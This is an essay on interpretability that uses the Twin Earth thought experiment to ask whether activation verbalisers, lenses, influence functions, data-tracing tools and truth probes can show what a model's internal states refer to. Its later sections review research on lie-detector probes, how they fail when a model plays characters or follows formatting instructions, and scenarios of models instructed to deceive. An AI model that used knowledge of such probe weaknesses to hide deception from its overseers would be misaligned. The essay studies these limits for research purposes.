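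Descriptions can also reveal information that a model does not report when it reads the text directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying the native language of people who wrote essays in English from descriptions of its activations than from the essays themselves. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same text through three versions of a model with different secret words and got three different descriptions, which text inversion cannot explain. But speakers of different languages leave traces in the strings they write, and models with different secret words have different weights, whereas twin models have the same weights and process the same strings.

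Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction rewards a sentence for identifying an activation, whether or not the sentence describes it correctly. They compare this with Kripke's point that a stick in Paris could fix the length of a metre without showing what a metre is.

Their objection also applies to single words. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "sand" and "water" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructed activations and the score would be the same. So if the verbaliser's "water" refers to a liquid, the reconstruction score is not the reason. The verbaliser uses the word in the ordinary way because it began as a copy of a model trained on ordinary text, learned from Claude's summaries, and was penalised for straying too far from its early style.

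### Words a model is poised to produce

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), reads words from an activation without a second model. It estimates which tokens an activation would make more likely, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers measured how small changes to an activation *h* at one layer affected the activations at the final layer, then averaged over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

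J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

Suppose nudging an activation in a certain direction raises the score for "water" by 0.6 in one prompt, by 0.3 in another and not at all in a third, for an average effect of 0.3. Averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from the effect of one prompt. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J, rescale the result and apply the model's usual last step, which converts final activations into token scores. The output is a ranked list of tokens.

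In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The researchers also recorded a fuller representation of each concept and split it into a part made from the lens's directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. This is good evidence that certain directions are closely connected with the model's own words. But the evidence is about tokens, and twin models have the same tokens and weights, and therefore the same lens.

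### Four pairings of describer and described model

Suppose researchers on each planet train a describing model for their own twin model. The two describing models are also identical, because the questions, answers and summaries in their extra training match string for string. Each twin model reads a passage about a local lake. The twin models' activations are the same list of numbers, and both describing models write "This activation represents water."

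We assume for now that the causal theories are right, so a model's states and words refer to whatever liquid the writers of its training text were in contact with. We can then give either activation to either describing model.

| Describing model | Described model | What the sentence means | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Earth | The activation represents H₂O | Yes |
| Earth | Twin Earth | The activation represents H₂O | No, it represents XYZ |
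| Twin Earth | Earth | The activation represents XYZ | No, it represents H₂O |
| Twin Earth | Twin Earth | The activation represents XYZ | Yes |

The string, the activation and any reconstruction score are the same in all four cases, but two of the sentences are false. When Earth's model describes an activation from Twin Earth, it is wrong in the way a traveller from Earth is wrong when he points at a lake there and says "That's water."

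Even a true description can mislead a researcher on Earth. If she read one from the last row, she would naturally take "water" in her own sense and conclude, falsely, that the activation represents H₂O. Asking for the liquid's chemical formula would not help her. The two training texts match, so if they included chemistry, people on Twin Earth must have written "H₂O" as the formula for XYZ. Both describing models would answer "H₂O", which would be true in the first and last rows and false in the other two.

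Mixed pairings also occur in ordinary research. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from an original model and then used them on versions of it that had been trained further. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), natural language autoencoders also work on lightly retrained versions of a model, with little loss in reconstruction. The biographies Karvonen and colleagues used describe invented people. Suppose one had instead described a real Maria Silva in Lisbon, while the name had appeared in the oracle's training data only in articles about another Maria Silva in Recife. If the oracle wrote "Maria Silva likes pizza", a causal theorist might say that its claim was about the woman in Recife instead of the one in Lisbon.

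The describing model's history can also be mixed. A laboratory on Twin Earth might train a copy of its own model on summaries imported from Earth. The copy's word "water" would then trace back to writers on both planets, and causal theories give no clear rule for how many imported summaries it would take to change the word's reference.

Other theories of content give different results for the table. All four sentences are true if both models' states and words are about watery liquid in general, or if the sentences attribute only the narrow content that the twins share. On Egan's view, the describing model has only supplied another possible gloss.

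### "My word 'water' refers to water"

The false sentences in the table came from describing models whose words had a different history from the activation. If a model describes its own activations, its words and its states come from the same training text. One could therefore argue that its own word gives the content automatically:

1. This direction is about whatever my word "water" refers to.
2. My word "water" refers to water.
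3. So this direction is about water.

The second step seems trivial. Any speaker whose word "water" refers to something can truly say "My word 'water' refers to water" without knowing any chemistry. Both Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ could have said it in 1750.

If the first step of this argument is true, the direction and the word have the same content, whatever that content is. A researcher then doesn't need separate theories for the word and the direction. She can also conclude that two directions have the same content if the first step is true of both for the same word used in the same sense. But the argument works only within one language. A French speaker can say just as trivially that "eau" refers to *eau*, but that doesn't establish whether "eau" and "water" refer to the same liquid.

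The argument also doesn't establish which substance the word refers to. Both twin models could give the same argument and reach a true conclusion, one about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

A researcher on Earth who reads the word "water" in a description can normally conclude that it concerns H₂O, because she knows that the model learned from text written by people who spoke her language and drank the same liquid as she does. This fact about who wrote the text is so obvious that it is easy to overlook as evidence, and she didn't learn it from an oracle, an autoencoder or a lens.

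The second step also assumes that the model's word refers to something. If language models' outputs are meaningless, as some philosophers hold, a model that produces the sentence says nothing true. The researcher could still truly say that *her* word "water" refers to water, but she would learn nothing about the model from that.

### Whether the word matches the activation

A model may choose the wrong word for its state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

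The study counts a report as genuine only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Both requirements are sensible, but a model could meet them without being able to tell H₂O from XYZ, since its twin would give the same report.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. They found that the models could often detect that something unusual had happened without being able to identify the concept. At the best layer for each task, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 13.9%. It named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald argue that the model gave even the correct answers because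 the injected vector made it more likely to talk about the concept, not because it recognised the concept.

Suppose a researcher injects a vector for "bread" and the model reports a thought about an apple. The model's word "apple" may refer to apples as reliably as anyone's does, but the injected vector is not about apples. To find the error, she has to compare the report with what she injected. In ordinary use she has injected nothing, so she needs other evidence, such as swaps with the Jacobian lens, that the activation is about what the word refers to.

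## What the training corpus would have to add: its text or its source

A model's corpus text is the strings it learned from, in the order it received them. Its corpus source is the people who wrote those strings and the things they were in contact with, including the liquid they drank and described. A researcher on Earth can know that this liquid was H₂O without reading any of the text, and she could read all of the text without learning it.

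The credit-scoring network in *Making AI Intelligible* illustrates the difference. The network receives each applicant as a list of about 100,000 integers. The bank can tell Lucie that one of them is her number of Twitter followers, but that is a fact about where the integer came from, and someone who had only the training file couldn't discover it.

Twin models share their corpus text, so adding that text to an analysis can't distinguish them. A researcher would need to know the text's source. Looking at the training data is a natural reply to the Twin Earth problem, and researchers now have several tools for linking a model to its data, but these tools work on the text rather than its source.

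### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would have turned out if one passage had been missing from its training data. Researchers could find out directly by retraining the model without that passage, but they would need a separate training run for every passage. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual shortcut as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

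where *z* is the training passage and *z′* is a test passage. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a passage. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying ∇L(z) by H⁻¹ estimates how the weights would shift without *z*, and they shift further where the curve is flatter. The last step multiplies this shift by ∇L(z′), entry by entry, and adds up the results.

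Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures 4 and 1 and no interaction between them. If ∇L(z) is (2, 1), multiplying it by H⁻¹ gives (0.5, 1). If ∇L(z′) is (3, −1), the influence is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0.5. Because the influence is positive, the model would predict *z′* less well without *z*; with 1,000 training passages, the loss on *z′* would rise by about 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005.

Now let *z* be "She filled the kettle with water", and let *z\** be the same sentence written by someone on Twin Earth. The tokens are the same, so ∇L(z\*) = ∇L(z), and swapping one sentence for the other does not change the estimate. An influence function can estimate the effect of removing a sentence, but the estimate does not depend on which liquid the sentence is about.

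Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, so it was unclear how well the method finds even the right text. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical construction from a corpus, trained one model on the full corpus and one on what remained, and picked out test sentences that only the first model got right. They then checked how many of the ten training sentences the method ranked as most influential came from the removed set.

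The share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for sentences like "The boy hurt himself". For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, it was at most 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things involved, such as Paris without France. These sentences may still have helped the model, so Sindlinger and colleagues do not count them all as errors. A more accurate method would give better lists of sentences, but they would still be the same for both twins.

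### Tracing a feature to its training passages

Interpretability researchers usually want to trace an internal item rather than a whole output, which they can do by replacing ∇L(z′) in the formula. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the gradient of *v* · *a*(x), the score of the model's activation on a test input *x* along a direction *v*. If *v* were a water direction, the method would rank training passages by their effect on the direction's activity. In their experiments, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, then removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained, and the new models behaved less badly.

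They also tested a much faster shortcut, which scores each passage by its own activation along *v*. It took 57 seconds instead of 1,170 for 1,000 examples. For a water direction, this amounts to listing the training passages that activate it most. Researchers already write labels from such lists, though usually with other texts, so the shortcut would add little to the evidence for the label.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, restrict the calculation to the weights of one component. They studied induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern, for instance by predicting B after "A B … A". Removing high-influence samples, up to 10% of the training samples, delayed the formation of these heads, and duplicating such samples sped it up. Removing or duplicating random samples had no such effect. Many of the influential samples were repetitive code, and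 one was almost entirely "Aczg" repeated. In a preliminary test on sparse autoencoder features, Chen and colleagues traced a feature for mathematical notation to passages full of LaTeX, a typesetting language. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces a set of rules over such features to individual training examples.

A researcher can explain an induction head from the training text alone, because the head copies repeated strings such as "Aczg" whatever their source. Tracing a water direction to the training passages that influenced it would explain how the direction formed, but the text of those passages could not show which liquid they were about.

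### Tracing outputs to documents

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches for exact matches between a model's output and its full training data. For the largest model it covers, this means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training data.
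2. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of output.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by how many relevant words they share with the conversation.

The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to search the training data for matches to an average response of 458 tokens. In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found those words in the model's training data. Liu and colleagues warn that finding a match in a document does not show that the document caused the output.

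A test on computer code confirms that the method depends closely on strings. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables in code snippets and then tried to find the originals. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true original ranked. Renaming changed the code's strings but not its origin, and the tool had trouble finding the original. With twin models, the origin is different but the strings are the same, so the tool returns the same documents.

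For most documents from the main training stage, the tool also gives the web address of the original page. The address is another string, which could be the same on Twin Earth. To learn about the source, someone has to follow the address to a page on her own planet's internet and find out who wrote the page. This often works on Earth, but it goes beyond analysing the corpus.

### Traces of fine-tuning

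Some researchers have recovered facts about training data from activations alone. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. They ran both versions on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between their activations,

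δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original),

at each of the first five tokens, in a middle layer. They then converted δ into words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write.

The random texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the results often revealed its subject. For one model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the top words included "Culinary". With these clues and up to five exchanges with each model, GPT-5 identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. Without the clues, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The traces seem to be a kind of overfitting to data on a single subject, since mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them.

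This method can detect a difference in training only if it changed the weights. The twins have identical weights, so subtracting one's activations from the other's would give a list of zeros. If laboratories on both planets fine-tuned their twins on the same documents about rivers, each would find the same trace of rivers.

The cake documents also show that a trace can indicate the subject of the training text without indicating its source. The documents were synthetic, and the researchers chose the false facts in them. The trace suggests professional baking, but it would have been the same if real bakers had written the same words, mistakes included.

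One of the 33 models learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers written by another model with that preference, and δ still pointed to cats. Barez and colleagues explain that a model can pick up another model's hidden preferences from data that seems unrelated to them. The source had its effect through the text, because the writing model's preference could reach the new model only by affecting which numbers it wrote. If a model with no preference for cats had happened to write the same sequences, training on them would have had the same effect.

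### What a record of the source would contain

Since no analysis of the text can recover the source, someone would have to record it separately. How much she should record depends on the theory of content. A causal theorist would want to know at least:

- who wrote the documents and which liquid they called "water";
- whether they used the word for whatever was the same liquid as their samples, as Putnam thinks people do;
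- where copied, translated or machine-written text originally came from;
- who wrote the answers and ratings in any later training.

For a theory on which a state's function is to track watery liquid in general, the first item could be much less specific.

If everyone who contributed to a corpus lived among H₂O, the record can cover this in one sentence instead of an entry for each of 3.2 billion documents. Mixed corpora are harder. Suppose 90% of the documents about water came from Earth and 10% from Twin Earth, but the Twin Earth documents were more varied and had 40% of the total influence on the water direction. A researcher would need the record to sort the documents by planet and an influence function to find the 40%. She would still not know what the direction refers to, because causal theories have no clear rule for whether to count documents or influence in a mixed history.

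Identical documents cause a further problem, because developers often remove duplicates from a corpus. If a page from Earth matched one from Twin Earth, their software might keep whichever it processed first. The surviving copy's origin would then be accidental and have no effect on the model's weights.

### Whether the source is a measurement or an assumption

The best argument for treating the source as something to measure is that researchers sometimes don't know it. Suppose a factory fine-tunes a model on maintenance logs with entries such as "Tank 3 low, refilled 09:00". Another factory's logs could contain the same entries even if its Tank 3 held solvent and the first factory's held water. A researcher who finds a direction for Tank 3 cannot learn from the logs what is in the tank, so she has to ask the factory. Synthetic documents raise the same problem, because a reader may not be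 able to tell whether a report describes a real event.

The case for treating the corpus's source as a background assumption is that every investigation takes some facts for granted. A historian who reads in an old letter that the river froze does not first establish what rivers contain. Nobody on Earth has a corpus from Twin Earth, so for "water" the question of source has only one serious answer. Learning something to which one gave probability *p* provides −log₂ *p* bits of information. Someone who thought the two planets equally likely would gain 1 bit by learning that a corpus came from Earth. Someone already 99.9999% sure would gain only about 0.0000014 bits, so it would be odd to require a new measurement to confirm it.

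These arguments apply to different models. For a general-purpose model and an ordinary word like "water", the background assumption is reasonable, and Chalmers's option of giving interpreters facts about the environment has almost no drawbacks. For private logs, invented documents or names that many people share, someone has to check the assumption. But even an assumption we are certain of is not evidence from inside the model. In both cases, a researcher who says what a direction refers to, such as H₂O, relies on a premise about the writers, even if stating it seems pedantic.

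### A model that moves to Earth

At least three outside factors could determine what a model refers to: the writers of its training text, the place where it runs, and the language of its users. Normally all three pick out the same liquid. To separate them, suppose an engineer copies Twin Earth's model to a server in Geneva, on Earth, without changing any weights. Both planets have a Lake Geneva. A woman beside Earth's lake asks the model about it, and a man beside Twin Earth's lake connects to the same server and asks about his.

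| What determines reference | "Lake Geneva contains water", to the woman | "The lake in front of you contains water", to the woman | "The lake in front of you contains water", to the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the training text | True, but about Twin Earth's lake | False | True |
| Location of the server | True | True | False |
| Language of the user | True | True | True |

The first column shows that what names refer to changes along with what "water" refers to. If the training source determines both, the model's answer to the woman is true, but it is about XYZ in a lake she has never seen. Only "in front of you" connects the model's words to her lake and makes the answer false.

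The location of the server is the least plausible of the three. Companies pass requests between data centres to balance the load, so a conversation could switch from being about XYZ to being about H₂O halfway through without anyone noticing. Chalmers notes that informational theories rely more on a system's current environment, whereas teleological theories rely on the one in which it evolved or learned. Informational theories might therefore seem to favour the server's location, but a text-only model's current environment is better described in terms of the users who send it messages.

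Interpreting the model's answers in the user's language makes every answer in the table true, which fits the principle that the best interpretation is the one from which users gain the most knowledge. This is a good account of what people learn from the model's sentences, but it works less well for a direction inside the model. Researchers often study a model before anyone else has used it, and on this account its directions would not yet refer to anything. If the researcher counts as a user, her label "represents water" would be correct on either planet, simply because she reads it in her own language. And when the man and the woman write at the same moment, one direction would have to refer to two liquids.

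If some causal theory is right, the source of the training text is the strongest of the three candidates for the direction itself. The direction formed before the move, which did not change it. This fits what externalists usually say about people. Oscar₁ would still mean H₂O by "water" on the day he landed on Twin Earth, though many think he would gradually come to mean XYZ if he stayed and learned from the people there. An unchanged model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so it cannot adapt this way unless its developers train it on text from Earth.

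Including the source also has an awkward consequence. Suppose the server in Geneva already holds the model from Earth, and the storage software deletes one of the two identical files to save space. Whether later answers come from a model that refers to H₂O or XYZ then depends on which file it deleted. A causal theorist can accept this. If someone has two indistinguishable photographs, one of each identical twin, and throws one away, which sister the remaining photograph shows also depends on which one was thrown away. But nobody who examined only the remaining file could tell which file had been deleted.

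### A form for stating claims

When researchers claim that part of a model represents something, they could avoid much of this confusion by stating the vehicle, the evidence, the reading they intend, and the source they assume. The table lists these for the water feature in GPT-2 Small, first for a claim about a token and then for a claim about a liquid.

| | Claim about the token | Claim about the liquid |
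|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Feature 11961 of a sparse autoencoder for the activations entering the first layer | The same feature |
| Evidence | It is active on the word "water" in passages from OpenWebText, and the output token it promotes most is "water" | The same, but evidence that the model uses the feature to represent the liquid is missing |
| Reading intended | The feature tracks the token "water" | The feature refers to H₂O |
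| Source assumed | None | The writers of GPT-2's training text lived among H₂O, and their word's reference passes to the feature |

The last entry combines a fact with a theory. The fact is easy to accept, since GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. The theory that reference passes from a word to a feature is much more controversial. Someone who intends a narrow reading can leave the source out, but should then say what the feature shares with its twin, such as a conceptual role. Someone who treats content as a gloss can give the purpose of the description under "reading intended".

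The claim about the token would be true of GPT-2's twin unchanged. The claim about the liquid would need "XYZ" in place of "H₂O" in the last two rows, even though the vehicle and the evidence would be the same.

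## Whether prediction, explanation and lie detection need wide content

Whether a researcher needs to know the source of a model's training text depends partly on her goal. If she only wants to predict what the model will write, she can ignore the source, because twin models produce the same outputs even when their sources differ. Fodor made a similar observation about people and concluded that psychology should explain behaviour by narrow content. His critics reply that we also want to explain why people succeed, fail and know things, and that this depends on their surroundings. The same disagreement arises when interpretability researchers look for a model's beliefs or try to detect its lies.

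### The argument from causal powers

Fodor's argument of 1987, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, has three premises:

1. Mental states cause behaviour because of their content. Oscar turns on the tap because he wants water and believes the tap will supply it.
2. A thing's causal powers, or its capacities to produce effects, are intrinsic to it, so exact duplicates have the same causal powers.
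3. Wide content is not intrinsic, because exact duplicates can differ in it.

It follows that the content that explains behaviour must be narrow.

Two reasons support the second premise. First, causation is local, so Oscar's surroundings can affect what he does only by changing something inside him. Second, we compare causal powers in the same circumstances. An astronaut who lifts a 100-kilogram weight on the Moon is not necessarily stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth. Similarly, Oscar₁ gets H₂O from his tap and Oscar₂ gets XYZ, but each would get what the other gets if they swapped places.

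Burge accepts that causation is local but denies that scientists have to classify causes by their intrinsic properties. Even if a heart and an organ that pumps waste were so alike that a surgeon could replace one with the other, it would be reasonable to distinguish them by what they do in their normal environments. Fodor later weakened the second premise. He accepted that some properties that aren't intrinsic affect an object's causal powers, such as being a planet, which depends on orbiting a star, while others don't, such as being in a universe where a certain coin landed heads. He argued that wide content is more like the coin property and so doesn't affect causal powers.

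Burge's example applies to twin models only if their water directions have different normal functions, and it is doubtful that training gave them different ones. For predicting outputs, Fodor's argument holds without any of his later qualifications.

### The same intervention on two planets

Suppose a user on each planet describes a flask of clear liquid in the same words and asks the local twin model what the flask contains. Both flasks hold H₂O. An expedition from Earth brought the one on Twin Earth. Both models answer "alcohol". A researcher then strengthens the water direction by the same amount in each model, and both answer "The flask contains water".

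The intervention had the same effect on both planets, as Fodor would expect. But if the causal theories are right, the answer on Earth is true and the one on Twin Earth, where "water" refers to XYZ, is false. If each user needs the liquid their word refers to, only the user on Earth has it. The models' activations can't explain this difference.

An internalist can explain it by describing what happened inside both models, then adding what is in each flask and which liquid the local people call "water". The internalist can then predict which user will succeed, without assigning wide content to the direction. Chalmers's narrow functions would work the same way.

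Externalists can reply that this misses a pattern. People on Earth can rely on their model about thousands of matters involving water because its states fit the facts about H₂O. This single explanation also covers what users come to know. Internalists could describe the pattern too, as a fit between the model's states and the liquid around its writers. Both explanations use the same facts about the environment, so the success of a model's users shows that we need those facts, but not that we must count them as part of the model's content.

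### Probes for truth

Truth probes are a good test case for this dispute, because a statement's truth depends on the world while a probe receives only activations. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took true statements from published tables and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They trained a small neural network on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for another. They described this as extracting the model's "internal belief".

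One false statement in the probe's dataset is "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density". On Twin Earth the same sentence would be about XYZ, and it would still be false, because frozen XYZ floats too. Nearly all statements in such a dataset would keep their labels on Twin Earth, so the difference in reference would not affect the probe's score.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find truth without any labels. They paired each statement with its opposite and trained a probe to give the two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that add up to 1 and are far apart. For each pair, the training minimises

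(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. But 0.01 and 0.99 also give 0.0001, so the formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Accuracy was often above 80%, but only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model in the study built like today's chatbots.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods on a model with 33 billion weights. Probes in the style of Azaria and Mitchell scored 83% on scientific facts at the last layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they scored 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 53%. The probes without labels scored between 50% and 57%. They had mostly learned to detect the word "not", and at the last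 layer their output averaged 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argued more generally that a probe can score well without detecting truth. Researchers can only use statements whose truth they are sure of, and on those statements many other properties coincide with truth, such as being both true and easy to check online. A probe that detected any of these properties would score equally well. Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. If your uncle is always wrong about share prices, you can make good forecasts by reversing his advice, but those forecasts are not his opinions.

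### From one truth direction to two

Later researchers included negations from the start. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction in their activations. They found this direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Changing activations along it could also change whether a model treated a statement as true. But the direction was not always the same for affirmative and negated statements.

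Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a proposed solution by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions. One tracks truth in general, and the other reverses when a sentence contains a negation. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the first for the general direction and the second for the one that reverses:

| | True | False |
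|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Negated | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

Subtracting the average for false affirmative statements from the average for true ones gives a vector in the direction (1, 2). A true negated statement then scores 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3 and a false one scores 3, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong. The direction (1, 0) gets all four cases right, but a researcher could not discover this without including negations. Similar reversals occur in real models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on affirmative facts almost completely reversed true and false negated facts in layers 4 to 10, but worked well on them in the middle layers.

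In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but failed to detect lies that flatter the user and lies in situations that reverse what honesty would normally look like. Probes trained on all the types together did well on all of them.

### Whose truth a probe follows

A model can also play a character who believes falsehoods. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes follow the character's beliefs or those of the model's default assistant. It uses 8,916 responses from three models told to act as 15 such characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician.

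The table gives some results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. In the second column of scores, both answers follow the instruction to play the character. In the last column, the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it.

| Probe | Each answer under its own instruction | Both under the character's instruction | Wrong answers obey a format |
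|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Trained on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe's training data included questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, so the true answer was not always the instructed one. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but its score of 0.976 on characters absent from its training data is good evidence that the change helped. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise concludes that a probe can fail because its training data did not distinguish the true answer from the instructed one, even though truth is still readable from the activations.

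Fictional characters were the hardest for the new probe. The researchers asked one of them, a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, whether British law permits only one political party. "Yes" is true in the novel and false in Britain, much as one sentence about water can be true on Earth and false on Twin Earth. But the instruction to play the character changes the model's activations, which gives a probe something to detect, while moving a model to another planet doesn't change them.

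von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They discarded questions on which this differed from the facts, so in their data a probe for default belief and a probe for truth would get the same score. To separate the two, researchers would have to include questions on which the model is sincerely wrong.

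### Four conditions for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state can meet to varying degrees. They set aside the question of reference, but it matters more for some conditions than for others.

**Accuracy** means that the state should be right about most questions on which we expect the model to have true beliefs, so it depends on the world. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only for reasonable beliefs, which twin models would share because they had the same evidence. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because "true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, lead to success". They say reasonableness might be the better standard for models trained on specially selected or synthetic text.

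**Coherence** requires a model's beliefs to be roughly consistent with each other and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. Twin models are equally consistent, but it is less clear what counts as rewording. If any two sentences with the same wide content count as rewordings of each other, Pierre's beliefs about "Londres" and London are incoherent, even though he has reasoned well. A narrow reading therefore suits this condition better.

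**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the state to work for cities, numbers and everything else. This is a condition on the vehicle and is the same for both twins.

The use condition requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If a researcher shifts its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper, she has evidence that the model used the belief. A twin would make the same change from "umbrella" to "newspaper", but to judge the new answer worse, she needs to know how well newspapers keep off rain. Friedman and Duede say that Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that truth directions meet this condition is still unclear.

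Accuracy is therefore the only condition that could by itself distinguish twin models, although judging use also requires some facts about the world.

### Two hundred statements

An invented example shows how much a truth probe's accuracy could differ between Earth and Twin Earth. Researchers on both planets test the same probe on the same 200 statements. Ten have the form "The liquid in this flask is water", each after a description of a different flask. All the flasks hold H₂O, including those on Twin Earth, which were brought from Earth. These ten statements are true on Earth but false on Twin Earth, where "water" does not refer to H₂O. The other 190 have the same truth values on both planets. The probe classifies all ten flask statements as true and gets 180 of the others right, so its accuracy is 95% on Earth and 90% on Twin Earth.

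If "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, the ten statements are true on Earth and false on Twin Earth. The probe's accuracy is

(180 + 10)/200 = 95% on Earth

180/200 = 90% on Twin Earth.

The activations and the probe's outputs are identical. A researcher on Twin Earth who didn't know where the flasks came from would mark the ten statements as true and report 95%. If "water" referred to any watery liquid, she would be right.

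Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition applies only where we expect a model to have true beliefs. Nobody would expect the twin to know about imported flasks, so the ten statements about them don't count. Without them, accuracy is 180/190, or about 94.7%, on both planets. Counting them would make the same internal state slightly more like a belief on Earth than on Twin Earth, which seems wrong because the twin reasoned just as well from the same descriptions. Accuracy would also be the same on both planets if the flasks on Twin Earth held XYZ. Measuring accuracy on fair questions therefore seldom requires a researcher to decide between H₂O and XYZ, though the statements must still be true or false of something.

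### Falsehoods and lies

Detecting a falsehood and detecting a lie are different tasks. Williams and colleagues point out that people say false things without lying when they joke, act a part or make a mistake. Suppose we instruct both twin models to deceive, and each writes "The liquid in this flask is not water" about all ten flasks. The truth probe still classifies "The liquid in this flask is water" as true. A detector that compares the probe's output with what the model wrote finds ten mismatches on each planet. A perfect detector of falsehoods would flag all ten statements on Earth and none on Twin Earth, where the denials happen to be true.

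Whether the denials on Twin Earth are lies depends on the definition of lying. Under one that von Klinski and colleagues cite, an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false, so both models lied ten times. A common definition in philosophy also requires the statement to be false, and by that standard only the model on Earth lied. Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies, uses a similar definition. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that a reply counts as a lie there if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The first definition better suits someone who worries about a model's intentions, because she would want to catch the denials on both planets.

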